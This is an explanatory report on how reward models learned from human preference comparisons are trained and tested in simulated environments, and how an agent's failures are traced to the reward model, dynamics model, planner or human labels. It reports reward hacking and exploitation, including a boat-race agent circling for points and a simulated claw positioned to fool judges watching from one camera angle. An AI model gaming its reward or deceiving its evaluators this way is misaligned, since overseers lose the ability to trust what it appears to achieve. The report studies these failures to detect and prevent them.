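# Reward models learned from human preferences in simulated environments: how they are tested and how an agent's failures are traced

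## The parts of the system and the problem of telling them apart

A reward model is a neural network trained on human judgements to give a piece of behaviour a numerical score for how good it is. Engineers use reward models in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. They use them mostly for tasks where nobody can write down a formula for success. The program learns to act in ways that the reward model scores highly, so the people who gave the judgements don't have to watch everything it does.

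Such a program can still behave badly. When it does, it is hard to work out which part to repair, because quite different faults can lead to exactly the same behaviour.

### The agent loop

An agent acts in an environment in steps. At each one, it receives an observation (in a video game, the picture on the screen) and sends back an action, such as a turn to the left. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment also returns a reward, which is a single number. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about unexpected machine behaviour, gives the example of a household robot learning to put away a mug. The robot gets positive rewards for actions that bring it closer to the goal, such as placing the mug in the sink, and negative rewards for failures such as breaking the mug.

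The policy is the part of the agent that chooses the actions. In some agents it is a trained network that maps each observation straight to an action. In others it is a planner, which searches over many possible sequences of actions before committing to one. Running a policy for a number of steps produces a rollout, and the ordered record of observations and actions is a trajectory. Many tasks come in episodes, stretches with a start and an end, like one race or one minute in an arena. Adding up the rewards over an episode gives the return:

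$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away is worth a little over a third of an immediate one. The value of a policy is its average return, and training adjusts the policy to increase its value.

### The parts that learn from data

All of this takes the reward as given, which is fine for chess. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is unclear which function. A simple approximation will often produce behaviour that scores well without doing what people want. Having a person score every step instead is impractical, because reinforcement learning can need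 hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of short clips covering less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, then trained a network, called the reward model, to predict their answers. The reward model produces a number at every step without further human input, and the policy trains on that number. Other researchers have collected different kinds of judgement, including a curve that a person draws alongside a video to show how well the task is going at each moment.

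Some systems also learn a model of the environment. This dynamics model is a network trained on recordings of behaviour to predict the next observation from past observations and actions. *RENEW* (2026), a paper on repairing such models with human preferences, uses the common broader term "world model". Feeding each prediction back in as the next input lets the model run by itself and serve as a simulator.

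In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) recorded 10,000 rollouts of random driving in a car-racing game. They trained one network to compress each frame into 32 numbers and a second to predict the next compressed frame. A driver that had learned in the real game could then drive inside the predictions. The world model predicted only frames and contained no information about the score, while a separate component of 867 parameters learned to drive from the reward. The systems in this report typically divide the work this way, with a dynamics model that predicts what will happen, a reward model that rates it, and a policy that picks an action.

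### Programmed simulators and learned ones

The word "simulator" covers two different things. One is a program that somebody wrote, such as an Atari game, a virtual robot built in the physics engine MuJoCo, or an arena made with the game engine Unity. The program tracks exactly where everything is, so the experimenter can have it compute a score and hide that score from the agent. Christiano and colleagues did this with seven Atari games and eight simulated robot tasks. Their agent learned only from answers about which clip was better, and they then measured its performance by the hidden score, which is called the true reward.

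The "true" reward is only the score that the experimenter has decided to treat as correct. Dharna and colleagues retell the case of CoastRunners, a boat race in which players also earn points by hitting targets along the course. An agent trained on the points found a lagoon where it could circle forever, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It did not finish the race, but it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. An experimenter who had adopted the game's points as the true reward would have counted the agent as a success.

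A learned simulator has no hidden score. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained a dynamics model of an arena with apples in it. The model outputs a sequence of 96-by-72-pixel images, without a count of apples eaten. To find out how a plan would really have turned out, an experimenter has to run it in the original environment. Rahtz and colleagues could do this because their "real" environment was a Unity program. They also chose their reward model's settings by checking how well the resulting agent did there, which they concede would not be possible for a real-world task.

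Researchers work in simulation partly because games cost little to run and often run faster than real time, as Dharna and colleagues point out. Failures also do no harm. In one version of the apple arena, the agent can fall off the edge, and a conventional agent that learned by trial and error fell more than 900 times, at best, before it stopped. Researchers can also repeat tests easily. For each version of the arena, Rahtz and colleagues ran their own agent fifteen times, at 100 episodes a run, with different random seeds and three separately trained reward models, so that a single unlucky run could not decide the result.

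For testing a reward model, though, the main advantage of a simulated environment is its hidden score. When the true reward is known, Christiano and colleagues can measure how much of it the agent collects. When it is not, they can only state the goal in ordinary language, watch videos and form an opinion, and they note that it is in this second situation that their method would be of practical use. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, likewise observe that comparison with a true reward is rarely possible outside benchmarks. The best tests are therefore available for the tasks that least need a reward model, because their scores could have been used for training.

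### An agent walks away from an apple

Rahtz and colleagues' agent was supposed to walk up to apples and eat them. In one episode, an apple was in plain view, but the agent turned around and headed in the opposite direction.

This agent chose its actions with a planner. The planner generated 128 random action sequences, and the dynamics model predicted the pictures that would follow from each. The reward model scored each predicted picture. The planner added up each sequence's scores, with a discount, carried out the opening actions of the sequence with the highest total, and then planned again.

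Suppose the reward model gives apples no value. The planner may well propose a sequence of actions that leads to the apple, and the dynamics model may correctly predict that the apple will grow larger in the frame. But the reward model then scores a frame full of apple at roughly zero, so a sequence that leads to a blank wall could score higher.

Or suppose the reward model is fine but the dynamics model is faulty, so the apple fades out of the predicted pictures after a few steps. The reward model would have given a high number to a picture with an apple in it, but it never received one.

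The agent could also fail when both models worked correctly. Every candidate sequence in this planner began with a random number of turns in one direction and then went straight ahead. If none of the 128 candidates stopped turning when the agent faced the apple, the planner had to choose the best of the sequences that missed it.

The video is the same in all three cases. It shows the arena and an apple that never moves, but the agent's choice depended on predicted pictures and predicted rewards, which no camera recorded. The hidden score shows that the agent ate nothing, so it reveals that there was a failure but not which part of the system caused it.

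The human judgements are a fourth possible source of the fault. A reward model that ignores an apple may be reproducing its training data faithfully. Rahtz and colleagues had people draw reward curves over clips from the dynamics model, which were often blurry, and told them to treat an apple as absent if it was partly missing or see-through and they were unsure. A reward model that learned to give no reward for a faint apple would then be matching its labels. Its outputs would look the same as those of a badly trained reward model, but the remedy is different, because more training on the same labels would only reinforce the error.

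People can also misjudge what they see. Dharna and colleagues describe an example from the 2017 work on human preferences in which a simulated claw was meant to grasp an object. The judges watched from a single camera angle. The agent learned to place the claw between the camera and the object so that the claw appeared to be holding it, and the judges approved. In such a case, a reward model can match every human label and still be wrong about the task.

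In the apple episode, Rahtz and colleagues traced the failure to the reward model by examining the sequences that the planner had considered and rejected. Without those sequences, they would have had to guess which part was at fault.

The difficulty arises even without a learned simulator. The usual way to test a reward model is to train a policy on it and watch what the policy does, but Gleave and colleagues show that this can mislead. A policy may behave badly even though the reward model is good, because the training algorithm may have failed to find a policy that scores well on it. Good behaviour can also hide an error in the reward model. Suppose an agent can reach three places, A, B and C, and the user prefers A to B and B to C. A reward model that has learned the order A, C, B will still send the agent to A, as the user wants. If A later becomes unreachable, the same agent will go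 to C, which the user likes least.

### Reward hacking and model exploitation

Two of these failures have standard names. One is reward hacking, in which the agent's behaviour raises the reward it is working for while the true reward stays low or falls. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines a stand-in reward as hackable if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

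Model exploitation occurs when a plan or policy looks good only because the dynamics model is wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines it as a case where the reward stays fixed and two policies rank in opposite orders under the learned and the real dynamics.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate reward hacking with a robot that can clean three rooms, each worth 1 point under the true reward. If the robot's reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen scores 0, although their true scores are 1 and 2. A reward that counts the attic and the bedroom is also incomplete, but it is not hackable because it never reverses the true ranking of two choices of rooms.

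*Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the conference version of the work by Ha and Schmidhuber, reports a case of exploitation. The task was a level of the game Doom in which monsters shoot fireballs and the score is the number of steps the agent survives, up to 2,100. In one setting, the dynamics model got stuck and never produced the fireballs. Policies trained inside it reached the maximum score most of the time but did worse than random play in the actual game.

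The definitions also make the attribution problem precise. In a finite environment, the value of a policy π is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

where R(s,a) is the reward for taking action a in situation s, and F counts how often the policy ends up doing that, with later occasions discounted. A reward model supplies R. A dynamics model determines F. The planner compares only the totals, so an error in either factor can reverse a ranking.

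*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that when a faulty dynamics model makes an agent prefer the worse of two policies, some wrong reward combined with perfect dynamics would produce the same mistaken preference. If π is the better policy in reality and π′ is the one the faulty model ranks higher, this reward can be defined as the visit counts of π′ minus those of π, both taken under the real dynamics. Under this reward, π′ beats π by the sum of the squared differences, which is positive. The reverse does not hold. If the reward depends only on which button the agent presses, and the two policies each press one button forever, an error in the reward can change their ranking but an error about the environment cannot. The proof shows only that such a reward exists, and a network trained on human judgements might never come near it. Still, it rules out any general method for identifying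 a faulty dynamics model just from which of two policies the agent prefers.

One symptom of exploitation is that the agent earns less in the original environment than the model predicted, which is easy to measure when that environment is available. *Dream-MPC* (2026), which describes a planning agent, reports this comparison for a simulated swinging arm, over three random seeds and ten test episodes each. The differences were small, and the paper concludes that the policy may not be exploiting the model. A large difference would have been harder to interpret. When an agent also predicts its own rewards, the predicted return contains errors from both the dynamics model and the reward model, so a reward model that predicts too much reward produces the same kind of gap as a dynamics model that leaves out the fireballs.

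## Learning a reward model from comparisons of behaviour

To decide whether a reward model caused a failure, an investigator has to know what its outputs mean, which depends on how it was trained. Reward models for simulated agents mostly still follow the method Christiano and colleagues published in 2017.

### The training loop

The method runs three processes at the same time. In the first, the policy acts in the environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more predicted reward. The second cuts pairs of clips from the policy's rollouts and sends them to a person to compare. The third fits the reward network to the comparisons collected so far and passes the updated network back to the first process.

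The three processes run asynchronously, so the reward changes while the policy is learning from it. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose on-policy algorithms, which learn only from the policy's latest rollouts and so don't rely on rewards from an outdated network.

The clips lasted between one and two seconds. Most of the judges were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. Their instructions told them to pick the clip in which "better things happen" and to judge only what they saw. Before judging clips from an Atari game, they had to play it for five minutes. They could call a tie or answer that they couldn't tell. They took three to five seconds per answer on average.

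The two clips in a pair usually start from different situations, because the method doesn't require an environment that can be reset to a chosen state. One clip may therefore look better only because the agent started in a good position. Judges were told to ignore this and other circumstances, such as how many lives the agent had left. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removes the problem by giving both clips the same start, goal and obstacles. Its judges also record a reason for each choice, and the network learns to predict the reasons as well as the rewards.

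People answer more questions early in training than late. In the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from a policy with random initial weights. After T frames, the labelling rate was proportional to 2,000,000/(T + 2,000,000), so it had halved by two million frames. The early answers keep the policy from training on an arbitrary reward, and the later ones give the reward model data on situations that only a competent policy reaches.

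### From answers to numbers

The judges never state a reward. The network gives each step of a clip a reward r̂, and the method adds these up over the clip and assumes that the clip with the higher sum is more likely to win the comparison:

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t,a^2_t)}$$

Here σ¹ and σ² are the two clips, o and a are the observations and actions in them, and the left side is the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip. This is the Bradley-Terry model, from 1952. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings is used to estimate the probability that one will beat the other.

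Training adjusts the network to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the network gave a low probability to the answer that the person chose:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{\text{answers}} \big( m \log p + (1-m) \log(1-p) \big)$$

Here p is the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip, and m records the person's answer. It is 1 if the person preferred the first clip, 0 if the person preferred the second, and 0.5 for a tie. Clip pairs that the person couldn't compare are not added to the database.

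Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 3 in the first clip and 1 in the second. The predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is e³/(e³ + e¹), or 0.88. If the person picks the first clip, the loss is −log 0.88, which is 0.13. If the person picks the second, the loss is −log 0.12, or 2.13, and training will lower the predicted rewards in the first clip and raise those in the second. If the person judges the clips equal, the loss is 1.13, and training will bring the two sums closer together.

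People make careless mistakes, even when one clip is plainly better. Under the formula above, a gap of 10 between the sums makes the predicted answer almost certain, so a single wrong answer would add about 10 to the loss. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. Random answers split evenly between the two clips, so the probability in the example becomes 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.05, or 0.84. No prediction can now go above 0.95, and no single wrong answer can add more than about 3 to the loss. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) describes this rule as switching 10% of the labels, but that would be a stronger assumption and would give 0.80.

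Comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point, because adding the same amount to the reward for every step raises both sums equally and leaves the predictions unchanged. Christiano and colleagues set it by convention, shifting the rewards to an average of zero and rescaling them to a constant spread before the policy trains on them.

Comparisons also don't determine how the reward is distributed within a clip. A 25-step clip whose rewards sum to 3 might get all of that from one step, or a little from each. Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, point out that many different reward functions would produce exactly the same answers, and they don't claim to recover the true one. This matters for anyone who plots a reward model's output frame by frame to find the moment where it went wrong, because the human answers constrained those numbers only through their sums over clips.

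### Several predictors and the choice of questions

Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble, usually of three reward networks. Each network trained on a random sample as large as the database, drawn with replacement, so some comparisons appeared several times and others not at all. For each network, they held out a fraction 1/e of the data, a little over a third, to check whether it could predict answers it hadn't trained on. They adjusted a penalty on large weights to keep the loss on the held-out answers between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. A higher ratio would suggest that the network was memorising its data. They normalised each network's outputs separately before averaging them, so that a network with larger outputs wouldn't dominate.

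The ensemble is also used to choose which pairs of clips people compare. A program draws about ten times as many pairs as people will see, has every network predict which clip a person would prefer, and selects the pairs whose predictions vary most. If three networks give probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 that the first clip will be preferred, the person's answer will be evidence against at least one of them. If all three give 0.5, the variance is zero and the program passes over the pair, even though no network favours either clip. The two clips may be equally good.

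Christiano and colleagues called their method of choosing questions by uncertainty a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing at random. The benchmark *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) later compared several ways of choosing questions on a simulated four-legged robot. Choosing by uncertainty gave higher returns than choosing at random, although it produced more ties. Choosing pairs to cover as many kinds of behaviour as possible brought no improvement.

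Zhou and Biyik (2026) say in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* that disagreement within an ensemble is still the most common rule for choosing which comparisons to request. They tested an alternative called information gain, which is the uncertainty of the averaged prediction minus the average uncertainty of the individual predictions. This measures the uncertainty due to disagreement between the networks. For predictions of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 it is 1 − 0.65 = 0.35 bits, and for three predictions of 0.5 it is zero.

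Zhou and Biyik tried five ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty on twelve simulated tasks, with only 60 comparisons each. They measured how well the reward model predicted held-out answers from a program that stood in for the judge. Information gain was the only rule for choosing questions that did at least as well as random choice with all five methods. Policies trained on the reward models from all five methods performed similarly, and did as well as or slightly worse than policies trained on the true reward, so a reward model that predicts preferences better doesn't necessarily produce a better agent.

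### The 2017 experiments

In the experiments with a hidden score, Christiano and colleagues compared three sources of reward: human answers, answers from a synthetic oracle (a program that always prefers the clip with more true reward), and the true reward itself.

On the eight robot tasks, agents trained with 700 labels did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward, though their learning was less stable. With 1,400 synthetic labels, they did slightly better than with the true reward. The paper suggests that the learned reward may give more guidance because it assigns value to behaviour that usually comes before success. Human labels were between half as efficient and just as efficient as synthetic ones, depending on the task, except on Ant, a four-legged robot, where human labels did clearly better. The judges had been told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and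 this guidance was more useful than the bonus for standing in the original score.

The seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human labels. On BeamRider and Pong, agents trained on 3,300 synthetic labels did as well or nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. On Space Invaders and Breakout, agents trained on synthetic labels never did as well as those trained on the true reward, but they still improved a lot. Human labels often worked about as well as 40% fewer synthetic ones. In Qbert, the agent trained on human labels failed to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, human labels led to better results than the standard algorithm with the true reward, because an agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, while the judges rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

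The evidence that a few hundred labels are enough is much stronger for the oracle than for people, because each human curve shows a single run, while the other curves average three or five. One of the authors also judged the comparisons for two of the eight robot tasks.

Other experiments used tasks that had no predefined score. A one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to make, and another robot learned to run on one leg from 800. With about 1,300 comparisons, an Enduro agent learned to stay level with other cars for much of the time, although changes in the background confused it. The researchers gave all the feedback for these experiments themselves, and the evidence of success is a set of videos.

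Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, and that the computing for one Atari run cost about $25.

The researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time, using synthetic labels. On the robot tasks, comparing single frames worked much worse than comparing clips, and would have taken many more comparisons to match. Longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame. In another variant, the oracle gave each clip's exact total reward and the network learned to predict it. This worked much worse than comparisons on the robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied widely. On Atari, where the researchers had reduced rewards roughly to their sign, neither approach was consistently better.

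### A reward model trained on early data only

In one of these tests, Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the beginning of training and did not update the reward model as the policy continued to improve. The results were poor. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it kept up extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of shots.

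This happens because a policy encounters different situations as it improves, and a reward model trained only on clips of the early ones captures only part of the true reward. An untrained Pong player constantly misses the ball and seldom wins a point, so its clips probably contain plenty of evidence that missing is bad but very little that scoring is good. An agent that maximises the resulting reward has no reason to end the rally.

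The choice of clips caused the endless volleys, though someone watching them might well suspect the policy, which seems to be stuck. The policy was scoring well on the reward it had, the reward model may have fitted every label it received, and the oracle's labels were correct. A test on held-out comparisons from the same early period would probably not have revealed the problem.

Christiano and colleagues concluded that people generally have to give feedback throughout training. New comparisons then cover the policy's current behaviour, including any trick it has found for collecting predicted reward. These comparisons correct the reward model only for the policy being trained at the time, so a different policy trained later on the finished reward model may reach situations that no judge saw.

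### Information in the end of an episode

An agent can also learn things from a simulated environment that its reward model doesn't capture. In the standard version of many robot tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls over. If the predicted rewards are mostly positive, the agent will learn to stay upright because it gets no more reward after a fall, even if its reward model takes no account of falling. The experimenter would then attribute this behaviour to the human feedback, although it came from the rules of the simulator.

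The undetermined zero point makes this worse. Adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change the predicted comparisons, but it changes what the agent should do when episodes vary in length. A positive constant favours prolonging the episode, and a negative one favours ending it quickly.

Christiano and colleagues therefore removed all episodes of variable length. In the robot tasks, they replaced the early ending with a penalty in the hidden score, which the agent had to learn about from the comparisons. In the Atari games, they still reset the game when it was over but didn't signal this to the agent, so it experienced one continuous episode. They also covered the on-screen score, because a network could have read it, and blanked the speedometer in Enduro.

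The original robot tasks include a penalty for large torques, the turning forces in the joints. Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty from the true reward because people watching a video can't see torque and so couldn't have conveyed it in their judgments.

### Scores, sketches and demonstrations

People can also rate behaviour directly instead of comparing examples. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) surveys methods in which a trainer watches the agent live and rates its actions. In TAMER, a network learns to predict the trainer's negative, neutral or positive response, and the agent takes the action with the best predicted response. COACH assumes that the response depends on how good the agent already is, since trainers tend to stop praising an action once it is routine. The two methods would learn different things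 from the same response, and in simulated tests, success depended heavily on whether the assumption about the trainer was right.

A person giving scalar labels has to apply the same standard every time. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because they found it much easier for people to be consistent when comparing two clips than when scoring them. Rahtz and colleagues had people draw reward sketches, which are curves over a video that give a value for every moment. These sketches supply the detail within a clip that comparisons leave out, but the person drawing them has to use the same scale across videos.

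*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons can rule out more candidate rewards than demonstrations or corrections can, provided that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. A comparison can rank any two trajectories, whereas a demonstration shows only that one course of action beats the alternatives from the same starting point. The result covers comparisons across the whole space of trajectories, so it doesn't show which kind of feedback is best when people have time to give only a few hundred answers.

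In practice the advantage of comparisons is less clear. Metz and colleagues compared six kinds of feedback in ten simulated environments, with 10,000 labelled examples of each kind. Other kinds matched or beat comparisons across the environments. Descriptions, here meaning scores for groups of similar situations and actions, generally gave the best results. But a program derived all the feedback from the true reward or from expert agents, so the study doesn't measure how hard each kind is for people to give. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions would be difficult to collect in reality.

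### Preference-based training in 2025 and 2026

The core of the method has barely changed. *PrefO2O* (October 2026) still adds up per-step rewards, applies the Bradley-Terry formula and minimises the cross-entropy loss. The most common kind of reward model in the field is a network that scores each step separately, according to *PrefMoE* (2026), and *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) calls this kind standard. The main alternative is a transformer, which processes the clip as a sequence, so a step's score can depend on earlier steps.

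Policy training has changed more. Many current systems build on PEBBLE, a 2021 algorithm that Lee and colleagues describe and test in their benchmark. Before anyone compares any clips, PEBBLE trains the policy to reach as many different states as possible, so that the first clips show more than random movement. It then learns off-policy, reusing old experience instead of discarding it. PEBBLE recalculates all the stored rewards whenever the reward model changes, because they would otherwise soon be out of date. In most of the benchmark's tasks, it beat an updated version of the 2017 method. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) runs inside the PEBBLE loop with between 500 and 5,000 comparisons on a walking task, which is still the same order of magnitude as in 2017.

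Some agents now learn the environment's dynamics as well as the reward. Nabail and colleagues train ensembles of reward models, dynamics models and value functions (which estimate the reward still to come after the end of a plan). Until the question budget is spent, a planner simulates sequences of actions and scores each by its predicted reward plus a bonus for uncertainty in any of the three. The bonus steers the agent to where its models disagree, so that it collects informative clips. After that, a trained policy takes over. This complicates tracing failures, because a strange action during the first phase may be exploration rather than a fault in any model.

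Another line of work, described in *MAPL* (2026), a paper on robot locomotion, replaces human judges with language models or with vision-language models, which take both images and text. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna, a vision-language model, rank three to five images of a simulated robot arm by how far the task had progressed. They trained the reward model with the Plackett-Luce formula, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings by treating each ranking as a series of choices in which the best remaining item is picked. If three images have predicted rewards of 3, 1 and 0, the probability of ranking them in that order is 0.84 for the first choice times 0.73 for the second, or 0.62.

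The best ranking setup averaged a final success rate of 86%. In every environment, at least one of the three ranking lengths matched or beat the other methods. This comparison favours rankings, because it takes the best of three results for rankings in each environment but has only one result for ordinary pairs.

Few of these recent studies use human judges. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling* does, and *PrefMoE* reuses crowdsourced labels on recorded behaviour. But Nabail and colleagues, *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* and the main experiments of Zhou and Biyik all use a program that answers from the true reward, sometimes with deliberate errors to imitate a person. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) does the same in its tests with synthetic preferences, and sets the noise so that the program picks the better trajectory with an average probability of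 0.9. When Zhou and Biyik tried labels from a crowd of real people, none of their five methods predicted the labels well, which they attribute to the annotators having different preferences.

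## Errors that come from the human judges

The training loop treats every label as correct, apart from a small allowance for random answers. If the judges make systematic errors, the reward model learns them. It then accurately predicts new answers from the same judges, so it scores well on the usual test with held-out comparisons.

Human preferences can differ greatly from the hidden true reward. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reported that, in two datasets about a simulated robot hand and a pen, 60% and 55% of the human preferences contradicted the true reward. A judge choosing at random would contradict it about half the time, so if the excess over half isn't due to sampling luck, carelessness can't explain it.

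A wrong label can have several causes. The judge may have pressed the wrong key, or may have a consistent bias, such as remembering mainly the end of a clip. Some judges want something that the hidden score doesn't measure, and sometimes the video doesn't show what happened.

Slips are the easiest of these errors to detect. If a judge presses the wrong key once in ten answers, even a perfect reward model will disagree with about a tenth of the held-out answers. Asking the same question three times and taking the majority answer cuts the error rate to about 3% if the slips are independent. Neither check detects a habitual error, because the judge gives the same wrong answer each time and the network learns to predict it.

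### The simulated teachers of B-Pref

To study such errors under control, Lee and colleagues put into their benchmark B-Pref a program that answers preference questions badly in specified ways. They call it a simulated teacher. It starts from the discounted total of true reward in a clip of H steps:

$$S_\gamma(\sigma) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r_t$$

It then prefers the first clip with probability

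$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp(\beta S_\gamma(\sigma^1))}{\exp(\beta S_\gamma(\sigma^1)) + \exp(\beta S_\gamma(\sigma^2))}$$

With γ = 1 and infinite β, this teacher is the synthetic oracle of the 2017 experiments. Each of the other five teachers differs from it in one setting.

The random teacher has β = 1. It nearly always picks the better clip when the two clips' rewards differ by 10, but it picks the worse one 27% of the time when they differ by 1. Its error rate therefore depends on the units of the reward, which differ from task to task.

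The short-sighted teacher has γ = 0.9, so it gives later steps more weight. In a 50-step clip, the last ten steps carry about two thirds of the total weight, and the first step carries less than 1% of the last step's weight.

The mistaken teacher works out the right answer and then reverses it with probability ε = 0.1, however obvious the answer is.

The skipping teacher refuses a question if neither clip reaches a minimum total reward. The indifferent teacher declares a tie if the two totals differ by less than a threshold. Both use the same threshold, which rises as the agent improves:

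$$\delta = 0.1 \times \frac{H}{T} \times R_{\text{avg}}$$

T is the length of an episode and R_avg is the agent's current average return. If an agent's average return is 600 in a 1,000-step episode, an average 50-step clip has a return of 30, so δ is 3.

Lee and colleagues published their results for each teacher mostly as charts, but Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) reran the same teachers and gave numbers in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*. The table shows their results for the PEBBLE algorithm. Each figure is the agent's true reward as a fraction of what an agent trained on the true reward earned, averaged over all of training, so slow learning also lowers it. The Sweep Into figures for skipping and indifference come from an earlier version of the study, *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement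 Learning* (2022).

| Teacher | Setting changed | Walker (1,000 questions) | Quadruped (1,000) | Button Press (20,000) | Sweep Into (20,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | none | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Random | β = 1 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Short-sighted | γ = 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Mistaken | ε = 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| Skipping | minimum reward δ | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
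| Indifferent | tie below δ | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.51 |

Walker is a walking robot with two legs, and Quadruped is one with four. In the other two tasks, a robot arm presses a button or sweeps an object into a hole. The standard deviations over ten runs lie between 0.14 and 0.28, so most of the small differences mean little. On Sweep Into with 10,000 questions, the random teacher scored higher than the oracle (0.51 versus 0.28).

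The large differences are more informative. Reversing one answer in ten cut performance by half on Sweep Into and by more than a third on Quadruped. Short-sightedness did less harm, probably because walking looks much the same at the end of a clip as at the beginning. Skipping and indifference did no clear harm on any task, and Lee and colleagues found that these teachers were more useful than the oracle on Quadruped. The oracle picks a winner even when two clips differ only slightly, and the network is then trained to account for that preference.

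On Quadruped, as the number of questions rose from 500 to 2,000, the agent with the oracle improved from 0.56 to 0.94, while the agent whose teacher made mistakes improved only from 0.48 to 0.55. More answers should average out independent mistakes, but here they hardly did. The mistakes therefore made little difference when labels were few and became the main limit only once labels were plentiful.

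Attempts to correct for these errors have had mixed results. Lee and colleagues adapted the 2017 allowance for random answers by softening each label from 1 and 0 to 0.95 and 0.05. The gains were marginal, though they show this only for Walker with 500 questions. Metcalf and colleagues trained the reward network to also predict what happens next in the environment. On Quadruped with 1,000 questions, the better of their two variants raised the result with the random teacher from 0.48 to 1.0, but with the mistaken teacher only from 0.53 to 0.63. The random teacher errs mostly on close calls, while the mistaken teacher can also reverse an answer about two very different clips, which causes a large update to the network in the wrong direction.

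These simulated teachers are still in use. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* adapts them to give yes-or-no verdicts on single clips, and *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) applies all five faults at once to every question. Lee and colleagues changed one setting at a time to isolate its effect, and they concede that possibly no single teacher models a real person exactly. All of the teachers start from the true reward. Their answers can distort it, but they can't reflect a different goal or an error caused by a misleading camera angle.

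### Judging by summed reward or by regret

The Bradley-Terry formula contains an assumption about how people judge: that they add up the reward inside the clip and ignore what came before and what will come after. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge the decisions instead. They propose regret, which measures how much the behaviour in the clip cost compared with the best available behaviour. When chance plays no part in the environment, it is

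$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

where V* is the best total reward obtainable from a situation onwards. The probability of preferring one clip then depends on the difference in regret, through the same logistic curve as before.

For example, an agent in a grid might receive a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches a goal. Two clips, each two steps long, start five steps from the goal, where V* is −5. In the first clip, the agent walks towards the goal and ends three steps away. In the second, it walks away from the goal and ends seven steps away. Both clips have a summed reward of −2, so the standard formula predicts an even split. The regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 for the first clip and −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 for the second, so the regret formula gives the first clip a 98% chance of being chosen, and most people would surely choose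 it too.

The two rules can also rank a pair of clips in opposite orders. Knox and colleagues describe one clip that ends just before a speeding car hits a brick wall, and another in which a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher summed reward because only the scrape reduces the reward before the video stops.

To see which rule people follow, Knox and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to compare pairs of clips of a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50. Road surfaces and roadblocks cost a dollar or two, and coins earned one. The subjects learned these amounts and drove the van themselves before judging 40 to 50 pairs each. The researchers dropped anyone who did badly on a comprehension test or who preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

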